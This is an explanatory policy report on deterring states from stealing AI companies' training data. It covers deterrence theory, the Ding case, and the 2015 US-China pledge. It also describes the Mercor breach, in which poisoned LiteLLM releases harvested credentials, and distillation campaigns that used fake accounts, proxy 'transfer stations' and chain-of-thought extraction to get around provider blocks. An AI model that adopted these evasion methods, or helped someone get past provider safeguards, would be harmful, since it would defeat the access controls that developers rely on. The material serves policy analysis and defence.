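# Can diplomacy and norms stop states from stealing AI companies' training data?

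## What can be taken from AI developers, and what it means to deter a state

AI companies train their models on data, some of which they keep private. Governments, above all the United States, accuse foreign states and the firms they back of taking this material by hacking, through insiders, and by collecting the answers of commercial AI models in bulk to train rival models. Secretly taking business information to benefit companies is called commercial espionage, as distinct from spying for security or policy. A government that wants to stop it can help its companies defend themselves, punish the state responsible, or turn to diplomacy, which covers requests, agreed rules and mutual promises of restraint. Diplomacy seems to require fewer resources than the alternatives, but its effect is hard to judge because it depends on what the other government thinks the data is worth and what consequences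 it expects for taking it.

### Training data, model weights and model output

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly its parts influence one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training adjusts these weights in stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, to give it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it with smaller, more carefully made datasets. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, which takes a great deal of human labour.

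Anyone can crawl the public web. The rest a company has to buy, commission, generate or collect from its users, and four kinds of private material matter most here:

- Curated text is writing that a company has selected and cleaned, and often paid for. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, from the developer of the Claude models, lists physical texts and non-public datasets obtained from businesses.
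- Expert-written answers show a model what a good response looks like. A company might pay a tax lawyer to write out a full answer to a difficult question about inheritance. For two Claude models of 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records data from labelling services and paid contractors.
- Practice tasks are problems with a checkable result, such as a faulty computer program that comes with tests which only a correct repair will pass. The developer rewards the model when it passes.
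- User records are people's conversations with the product and their ratings of its answers. Under terms that took effect in September 2025, Anthropic may train on chats unless the user switches the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025).

Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, described the search for datasets that improve a model as a major part of cutting-edge AI research in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). If she is right, a finished private dataset is worth more than the wages spent making it, because it also reflects a lot of trial and error about which examples help. Someone who copies it avoids both the wages and the trial and error. The law can treat such a dataset as a trade secret, meaning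 information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. But the owner still has the original after it is copied, so they may not notice the theft for a long time, and no court or treaty can undo what the copier has learned from it.

Theft of a model's weights is a larger loss to its developer than theft of the training data. The weights are the finished product, in a file that Toner put at several terabytes for the leading models, and a thief who has them can run or modify the model without repeating the research. A thief with only the training data still needs chips, engineers and a workable training method. Stolen data is therefore most useful to a state whose companies can already train strong models but are short of good data.

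Developers sell their models' output, the text or code that a model returns to its users, so it is not secret in the ordinary sense. But it can be used for distillation, the practice of training one model (the "student") on the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). Toner pointed out that major companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and that academics distill commercial models for research with little objection. Distillation becomes contentious when a competitor does it against the provider's terms of service. It cannot fully reproduce a model, and it requires an existing teacher, so it does not directly advance the frontier. It can still be very efficient. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who refined highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system.

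A rival who asks a model thousands of hard questions and keeps the answers ends up with something that resembles the expert-written set the model's developer paid for, so output and training data overlap. Toner suggested that, to the extent distillation recreates a competitor's training data, it could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. This legal uncertainty matters for diplomacy because it is easier to ask a government to stop burglary than to stop a breach of contract whose legal status is unsettled.

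The material can be taken in three ways. An outsider can break into the network of a developer or its supplier, as happened in April 2026 to Mercor, which provides training datasets to leading American companies. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, can misuse existing access. Someone can also sign up as a customer and collect a model's output in bulk. The developer can see every request, but it has to pick out the hostile ones from many that look similar, and Toner warned that tighter filters are likely to flag legitimate customers too.

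### From ordering theft to tolerating it

A foreign company that takes data may have acted for its government, with its approval, or without its knowledge. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), an Atlantic Council issue brief, proposed a spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks, ranging from those a government conducts to those it supports, encourages or ignores. A government is most directly involved when it orders the theft of training data, for instance by assigning it to a military hacking unit. It supports theft when it knowingly pays for it or supplies the tools. It encourages theft when it rewards companies for closing a technological gap and signals that it will not ask how they did it. It ignores theft when it learns of the practice and takes no action against the people responsible.

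"State-sponsored" properly covers only theft that a government orders, pays for or knowingly supports. Usage varies, which affects how much theft people attribute to states. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a study from a European think tank, uses "state-backed" for any level of state involvement from encouragement upwards. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a narrower pledge that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking for commercial advantage. A government could technically keep that pledge while encouraging its companies to keep stealing.

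Placing a case on this scale requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), treats attribution as a matter of degree. Investigators can often trace an attack to a machine, but its location doesn't show who gave the order. Observers widely blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, until American prosecutors identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and a US citizen. Even good evidence has to satisfy several audiences. A victim government may trust its own secret intelligence, and the accused state knows what it did but not how much the victim can show. The public wants proof that the victim government can't publish without exposing its sources.

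Healey argued that policymakers should worry less about forensics, because knowing who is to blame for an attack can matter more to them than knowing who carried it out. In his view, a nation should answer for major attacks that come from its territory or its citizens. This makes attribution much easier and extends responsibility to governments that merely ignore such attacks. It also risks blaming a government for people it did not know about or could not control.

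### Appeals, agreements and norms

A diplomatic appeal is a request or protest from one government to another, with no stated penalty. An agreement adds a promise from the other side, which may be a binding treaty or, like the 2015 pledge, a political commitment. A norm is a shared expectation about what states should not do. It may be written or unwritten and is usually not legally binding.

*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) gives the fullest account of how norms apply to hacking. It uses a standard definition of norms from political science, "collective expectations for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", and breaks it into identity, behavior, propriety and collective expectation. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2022) draws on the same work to separate norms from binding law, though Finnemore and Hollis stress that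 the two are entangled, since a treaty can establish a norm and an accepted norm may later become a treaty.

Each part of the definition poses a problem for training data. Identity concerns who is subject to the norm, and a norm for governments may not reach the private companies that do much of the distilling. Behavior is the forbidden act, which states would have to agree on. They could do so easily for breaking into a server, but sending questions to a public product is harder because the same questions might serve research or copying. Interface found a similar weakness in an existing United Nations norm against damaging critical infrastructure, since states have no common definition of the term and some keep their lists secret. Propriety is the basis for calling an act wrong, whether law, politics, professional standards or culture. Finally, the expectation has to be collective, so there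 is no norm if only the United States believes that taking training data is wrong.

Some norms grow out of habit. Finnemore and Hollis observe that when people meet in the same conference room for a week, they soon think of particular chairs as belonging to particular people, although nobody made a rule. States know that a practice can become accepted if nobody challenges it. Finnemore and Hollis interpret the May 2014 US indictment of five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies as an attempt to stop commercial hacking from becoming normal. If they are right, a protest can be worth making even when the accused government ignores it, because silence would count as consent.

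Most norms that matter for regulation need deliberate work by people, organizations or states known as norm entrepreneurs, who name a problem, propose a rule and recruit supporters. How they frame the problem can strongly influence the response. "Distillation attack", a phrase now common in American discussion, groups the practice with hacking, whereas "training on purchased answers" would suggest a commercial dispute. If enough actors accept a norm, its adoption may accelerate into a cascade, though Finnemore and Hollis admit that social science is poor at predicting when. Entrepreneurs can use incentives such as trade deals or sanctions, or they can use persuasion and socialization. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, adds that they can appeal to an actor's wish for a good reputation.

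States may agree to a norm without meaning it, which Finnemore and Hollis call insincere conformity. Experts in 2016 were already debating whether China's 2015 pledge was an example. Finnemore and Hollis caution against dismissing such promises. The Soviet Union was insincere when it accepted human rights commitments in the 1975 Helsinki Accords, but those commitments gave its critics a text to hold it to. States can also agree on a rule for different reasons, as when one wants to protect its inventors and another wants to avoid tariffs. Such an agreement may work well enough until one of those reasons goes away.

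### Nye's four means of deterrence

Nye defines deterring someone as making them believe that an act will harm them more than they expect to gain from it. He identifies four ways to deter states and other actors in cyberspace.

Punishment is the familiar way to deter a state. The victim threatens a penalty, which need not resemble the offence. A government can answer hacking with sanctions, indictments or trade restrictions, for example. The threat depends on the victim identifying the offender and on the offender believing that the penalty will follow. Nye notes reasons an offender might doubt this, including trade officials who dislike adding hacking to difficult negotiations, and companies that fear reprisals and find it cheaper to absorb the loss.

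Denial means making the act unlikely to succeed, or too slow and expensive to be worth trying. It works even when the defender cannot identify the attacker, because the same defences apply to everyone. Nye expects good defences to stop most unsophisticated attacks, but he also expects a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences at least some of the time.

Two countries are entangled when they depend on each other so much that an attack by one on the other also hurts the attacker, even if nobody retaliates. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out what this would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. Entanglement seems to protect training data less than it protects, say, a power grid. Copying a dataset leaves the victim's business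 running, so it doesn't damage the attacker's exports the way blacking out a trading partner's cities would.

Norms can deter a state because breaking them damages its reputation. Like punishment, they need some attribution, because nobody can shame an unknown offender. Nye's main example is the non-use of nuclear weapons. American commanders treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment in the 1950s, but decades of restraint have since made their use much harder to contemplate. In his less encouraging example, the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons in the 1970s after a treaty with weak verification provisions had banned them.

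Purists would reserve the word "deterrence" for punishment and denial, but Nye considers this a semantic question and cares more about which causes change behavior. The more substantial dispute is whether any form of deterrence works against hackers. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes scepticism as the prevailing view, while Nye (2022), in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, calls the claim that deterrence fails in cyberspace simplistic. Still, when Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 AI security leaders and experts to rank possible measures for *AI Security Priorities*, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance.

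### A one-time model of the decision to steal

A single inequality captures much of this. A state steals if

s × B > c + p × S

where s is the chance that the theft succeeds, B the gain if it does, c the cost of the attempt, p the chance that the victim identifies the state, and S the penalty that follows. The left side is the expected gain and the right side the expected cost. The state pays c whether or not it succeeds, and the penalty depends only on identification, so a failed attempt can still bring one.

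Suppose that B is 100, c is 5 and S is 300. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If theft always succeeds and the victim identifies one thief in five, the state expects to gain 100 and lose 5 + 0.2 × 300 = 65, so it steals. The table varies one or two terms at a time.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Does theft pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: s = 1, p = 0.2 | 100 | 65 | Yes |
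| Better attribution: p = 0.4 | 100 | 125 | No |
| Better defence: s = 0.5 | 50 | 65 | No |
| Some of both: s = 0.8, p = 0.3 | 80 | 95 | No |
| p = 0.4, but the penalty follows only half the time | 100 | 65 | Yes |
| A norm raises S to 500 | 100 | 105 | No |
| A norm lowers B to 60 | 60 | 65 | No |

From the starting point, theft stops being worthwhile once p passes about 0.32 or s falls below 0.65. Neither improvement in the "some of both" row would be enough alone (80 against 65, and 100 against 95), but together they are. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* makes the same point: a major intelligence agency will probably get through most defences, but defence combined with a threat of punishment can still affect its calculation. This effect is fragile. The row about half-hearted enforcement shows that doubling the rate of identification achieves nothing if the thief learns that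 the victim punishes only half the time.

A bare appeal does very little in this model. It does not change the developer's defences, so s and c stay the same. The stolen data remains just as useful, and by definition the appeal states no penalty. But an appeal can change the thief's estimates of these quantities, and deterrence depends on those estimates. If the appeal includes evidence, the thief may realize that p is higher than it thought. If it comes from a government with a record of sanctions, the thief may infer an unstated penalty. In both cases the effect comes from capabilities that the appealing government already had. An appeal might also reach leaders who did not know what their subordinates were doing, or had not considered the diplomatic consequences. Nye stresses that different parts of a government often perceive the same risks differently.

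A norm can do more, in two ways. It can raise S, because other governments think less of the offender or join in punishing it. This added penalty is still multiplied by p. If the chance of identification is only 0.05, even a penalty of 500 gives an expected cost of 30 against a gain of 100, and a state that conforms insincerely will steal wherever it expects to stay hidden. A norm can also lower B, the value the state itself places on what it takes. A government may come to see commercial theft as beneath a country of its standing, or may worry that tolerating theft abroad will teach its companies to steal from one another at home. A lower B restrains a state even when nobody is watching, but it is much harder for an outsider to bring about.

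The model assumes that the state itself commits the theft and makes only one decision. When a government merely tolerates theft, its companies carry it out and keep the gain, while the government decides whether policing them is worthwhile. To change that decision, a foreign penalty has to hurt the government more than the political and economic effects of a crackdown would. Otherwise, the penalty has to fall on the companies directly. States also deal with each other repeatedly, so a theft now can make the other state less restrained later.

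## Recorded cases of data taken from AI developers, and the role of states

There is no public proof that a government ordered or paid for the theft of AI training data in any of the cases below. The most serious official claim came from three American agencies, which said in September 2026 that China's government probably knew six Chinese companies were collecting the output of American models in bulk. The public record may well understate what states do, and is a better guide to what companies and individuals do. Extortion gangs advertise what they have stolen, and a company that sells access to its model can keep logs of who used it. An intelligence service that copied a dataset would try to leave no trace, and a government that caught it might stay silent to protect its sources.

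### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence described in the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young company in China, then began to set up his own company there. He told investors that he could copy Google's technology, adapt it, and use it to make a supercomputer for AI. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

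The files described the technology that Google uses to train large models: its custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's list includes neither training data nor model weights. The best-documented theft from an AI developer is therefore related to the problem in this report, but is not an example of it. The files would have helped someone who already had data but lacked the engineering to use it at scale.

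Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains, only economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state. To show this connection, prosecutors pointed to presentations in which Ding cited China's national AI policies, and to his application in late 2023 to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract skilled people to China. In the application, he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. According to the Justice Department, the evidence also showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop a supercomputer and custom chips. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

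In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage half of the verdict. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he ruled that prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to hand secrets to an official, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). By the last months of 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, which further weakens the connection to the state.

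Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The prison term may have been short partly because of how the judge saw the crime, which he called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the remaining convictions.

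Guilt under American economic espionage law depends on what the thief intended, whereas a state's place on Healey's spectrum of state responsibility depends on what its government did. A thief who meant to help the Chinese government could be guilty of economic espionage even if no Chinese official knew of him. In Ding's case, neither the prosecutors' summary nor the reported ruling describes an official who asked for the files or knew that he had them. The nearest thing to a state role is the talent plan, which offered rewards to people who brought useful skills to China. That offer could encourage theft if officials didn't ask where the skills came from, but it also attracts people who have stolen nothing.

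In October 2026 the US government sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, along with the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus and three related partnerships, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). It did not need the espionage convictions to do this, because the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a state is involved.

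Insiders also carry secrets from one American company to another. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a civil suit by Scale AI, which prepares training data for model developers, against a competitor. Scale alleged that a former executive took over 100 confidential files with him to Mercor, including some about Scale's plans for a major customer. The suit involves no foreign state. It is a useful comparison for Ding's case because people who change jobs have private reasons to take files, so the new employer's nationality is not by itself evidence that a government was involved.

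### The breach at Mercor

Half a year after that suit, Mercor was itself the victim. The company recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) trace how the attackers got in:

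1. A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained the login details of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free tool that connects applications to AI services.
2. In late March 2026 the group used those details to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for roughly 40 minutes.
3. The poisoned code collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed it. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.
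4. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for sale. How the gang obtained it remains unclear, though security researchers believe the two groups were cooperating.

It is unclear whether the haul contained much training data. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, it consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These already add up to slightly more than four terabytes, with no separate entry for customers' datasets. But text takes up little space, so one of the listed items could include a great many expert-written answers. According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets were exposed are unconfirmed.

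The customers' reactions suggest they considered the risk real. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. Part of their concern was that a supplier like Mercor may know how each customer selects its data and what instructions it gives to the people who write and grade answers. A competitor who learned this could avoid some of the trial and error that makes a private dataset valuable, even without obtaining the dataset.

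Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the hackers allegedly wanted $1 million for non-exclusive use of the data, while Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files held even one day of finished expert work, a buyer could have paid less than Mercor paid in wages for that work. Kannegieter thinks Chinese developers will "surely" try to get this data. He infers this from accusations that they distil American models, and he offers no evidence that any of them bought it.

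Chinese developers can also buy expert data openly. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, relays a Forbes report from August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Mercor earned about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. The $500 million figure is uncertain because two entrepreneurs derived it from market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it is even roughly right, stealing ordinary expert data mostly saves a lab money, since it could have commissioned something similar. But no supplier should be willing to sell a private set that OpenAI designed for its own next model.

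TeamPCP and Lapsus$ are criminal groups, and no state link has emerged. They steal data and then auction it, so a government or company can benefit without taking part in the break-in. This complicates diplomacy because the wording of the 2015 pledge does not clearly cover buying files that someone else has stolen.

An earlier intrusion at OpenAI looks similar in this respect. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

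Developers most fear the theft of a leading model's weights, but Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, and neither of the 2026 cases described here involved weights. Officials and experts still worry about what comes next. In written testimony to the House select committee on China in April 2026, Mahmood called current methods of taking American AI "inherently escalatory" and expected them eventually to involve substantial support from China's security services. The known file thefts neither confirm nor refute this forecast.

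### Output collected in bulk

Much more evidence exists about the taking of model output, because the companies that sell it can see the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its Claude models more than 16 million requests and collect the answers. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to the House committee, focusing on DeepSeek. It linked DeepSeek employees to accounts that reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries to hide where the requests came from.

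In a document from that February, which Toner also cites, Google described frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract its models' abilities, so the practice extends well beyond China. Google said it had not seen state hacking groups attack its leading models directly.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA collects foreign intelligence, and CISA is the US civilian cyber-defence agency. The agencies added three companies to Anthropic's list and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The table combines the advisory's allegations with Anthropic's earlier counts.

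| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count in February | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | From late 2024, collected reasoning, legal and writing skills for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | From mid-2025, collected software engineering and mathematics skills; used Claude Fable 5 for Kimi-K3 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | In late 2025, collected reasoning and software engineering skills for M2 |
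| Alibaba | Not named | In late 2025, used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve coding, customer-service dialogue and image work |
| StepFun | Not named | From late 2025 to early 2026, used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding |
| Z.AI | Not named | By mid-2026, distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 |

The agencies say the companies tried to avoid notice. American developers restrict access from China, so the companies allegedly sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers who hide where the requests come from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also tried to extract the models' "chain of thought", the working that a model writes out before its answer, which is more useful for teaching a student model to reason than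 the answer alone.

These accusations deserve some caution because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and would benefit from restrictions on them, though they also hold the logs. The advisory lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025, so it cannot have been trained on either. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3, and the agencies may have had later versions in mind, but they did not say so. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and reuse, so training on its answers breaks no access restriction. These problems don't undermine the general claim that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but they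 make the advisory a poor basis for saying which American models were used to train a particular Chinese one.

The agencies say that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They allege that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns, but not that it ordered, funded or helped them. On Healey's spectrum, awareness alone would amount to ignoring the practice, which falls short of sponsorship. It would not break a promise worded like the one from 2015, even if that promise covered distillation as well as hacking.

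### What Chinese documents show about Beijing's role

Reuters journalists examined the Chinese side of the question by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries their account from November. It shows that distillation is spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, that companies are building software to automate it, and that specialist workers are preparing the training material.

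Several of the projects are small and openly documented. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the answers before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming task.

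The Shanghai researchers published their method and so apparently saw it as ordinary research, which is some evidence that no norm against it exists among Chinese engineers. This tells us less about the companies in the September advisory, which allegedly tried to hide what they were doing. The researchers did have a professional objection to relying too much on distillation, which they warned could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

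In the documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use, particularly in manufacturing, but it does not instruct companies to distil American models. Companies can follow this advice by distilling Chinese models. For example, a factory that needs a small model to inspect welds could distil one of Alibaba's large models, and no American company would have grounds to complain.

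A published industrial plan would be unlikely to include an instruction to target American companies, so public documents can't rule one out. The review and the advisory together suggest that China's government promotes distillation in general, probably knows that some companies do it against American providers' terms, and has not stopped them. Stronger claims would need evidence that neither source has made public.

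### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

People disagree about what to call the bulk collection of a model's output, partly because the phrase covers several acts. A university group that asks a model 5,000 questions is doing something quite different from a company that collects output through thousands of fake accounts.

The case for calling it breach of contract is the simplest. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, subject to exceptions, and that Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the campaigns "malicious" but also describe the unauthorized access as a violation of terms of use. However, a contract binds only those who accept it. If a company in Beijing breaks a contract with an American company, that is a private wrong, and governments do not normally treat such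 disputes as matters for heads of state.

Many American officials and commentators call distillation attacks theft. Uren (2026), for instance, writes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that they "steal the proprietary capabilities" of American models, although he doubts that Washington's plans will worry Chinese labs. The legal argument depends mainly on trade secret law. Under American law, misrepresentation is an improper way to acquire a secret, but reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it was made) is a proper one. Someone who opens an account honestly and learns from the answers looks like a reverse engineer who has broken a contract, while someone who uses false accounts and disguised locations looks more like a fraudster.

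The provider also has to show that there was a secret to take, which is hard when it sold the answers to a customer. Its best argument may concern the chain of thought. Some providers hide their models' full working and show users only a summary, so anyone who tricks a model into revealing the rest has obtained something the provider tried to protect. A second argument is that millions of answers together can show what no single answer does, such as how the developer taught the model to handle a whole class of problems. Toner's suggestion that distillation might recreate a competitor's training data is a version of this argument. Until courts rule on such claims, it remains legally contested whether taking a model's output is "theft", unlike the taking of Ding's files.

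Defenders of the practice reply that distillation is a standard technique and legal in itself, and Chinese officials have taken this position with their American counterparts. They are right about the technique, which the September advisory also calls legitimate and useful, but its legality does not excuse the use of fake accounts. Because the technique is legitimate, a request to stop "distillation" is too broad for any government to accept. An appeal that objected only to the deceptive access would have a better chance.

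### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The two sides also disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, and according to the September advisory, it is the core of the six companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, because if distillation explains the progress, restrictions look more promising to Washington and Chinese engineers deserve less credit.

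It is hard to judge from volume alone how much the output of American models contributed to DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so even ten billion tokens of American output would add less than a tenth of one percent. But the first stage of post-training used only about 1.5 million examples, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek equal about a tenth of that number. Nobody has shown that those exchanges went into V3, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it suggests that an amount too small to matter in pre-training could matter a lot in post-training. Quality also matters, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a student model more than millions of routine ones.

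Distillation saves money as well as effort. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it is attractive because a Chinese team can make one expensive query to an American model, get the answer to a hard question, and reuse that answer in training for as long as it likes. This is particularly useful to developers who are short of chips, though they still need computing power to train the student model and serve it to users.

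A fair test of whether distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress would compare two models with the same design and computing budget, only one of which was trained on output from American models. The companies that could run this experiment have little reason to publish the result. Without it, the claim is plausible for some skills, such as coding and step-by-step reasoning, but unproven for Chinese models as a whole.

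The answer affects how much the United States would be asking of Beijing. If the American official is right, Washington wants China to give up its companies' main way of keeping pace in a field that both governments consider strategic, and a polite request has little chance of success. If the people close to Chinese developers are right, China would lose much less by showing restraint, but the United States would also gain less from it than its officials expect.

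## The 2015 US–China agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a promise not to take AI training data is the pledge that Obama and Xi made on 25 September 2015. It involved the same two governments, the US and China, and concerned private companies' secrets, which China denied stealing. Breaches by suspected Chinese groups fell by about 90 percent in the two years to mid-2016, according to figures from the security company FireEye in the Reuters article *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (Fortune, 2016). But most of this fall came before the pledge, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

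### From protests to a summit

American officials had complained about Chinese hacking for years, but few people outside government paid attention until early 2013. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the main study of this period, credits much of this change to Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought. That February, Mandiant traced years of theft from companies to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The hackers had carelessly used the army's hacking infrastructure, which bypasses China's internet censorship, to log in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded, but the chairs of both congressional intelligence committees backed Mandiant's findings.

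Neither exposure nor protest stopped the hacking. The two governments agreed in April 2013 to set up a working group on cybersecurity, and in May the Pentagon publicly accused the Chinese military of breaking into government and commercial networks. Obama planned to raise the issue with Xi at a summit in California in June. Just before they met, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA, and public attention moved to American spying. FireEye's figures suggest that Chinese groups were inside more networks that September than when Mandiant published its report.

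In May 2014 a U.S. grand jury indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for hacking and economic espionage against six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries. These were the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers* (2014). Prosecutors chose cases in which the theft could help particular Chinese companies. One officer allegedly hacked the reactor builder Westinghouse in 2010, while it was building four power plants in China and negotiating terms with a Chinese state-owned company. Prosecutors said another state-owned company had "hired" the unit to build a secret database of corporate intelligence.

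China first responded to the indictment by denying the charges and suspending the working group. This ended the only formal channel for cooperation on the subject, according to *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the American assets of anyone responsible for, or complicit in, significant hacking for trade secrets. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. According to *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" on 16 September, nine days before the summit.

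Xi had already sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party official in charge of the police and courts, to Washington. Meng spent four days there from 9 September and discussed hacking with the national security adviser, the FBI director and the secretary of homeland security. Rollins and colleagues also cite press reports that China arrested a handful of hackers at American urging before Xi arrived. The United States did not impose the sanctions. Because China made its promise under threat, the episode tests diplomacy combined with a threatened penalty rather than diplomacy alone.

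### The wording of the pledge

The two leaders signed no joint document. They described the terms at a press conference, and each government then published its own summary. Chua found the two summaries nearly identical on this point. The American one, The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), contains a single sentence about commercial hacking, and each phrase in it limits the promise:

- **"neither country's government"**: The promise covers governments. Companies, criminals and freelance hackers made no commitment.
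- **"will conduct or knowingly support"**: A government may not carry out the theft itself or help someone else do so. The text doesn't mention encouraging or tolerating it. "Knowingly" also gives national leaders a defence if a military unit sells its services without telling them.
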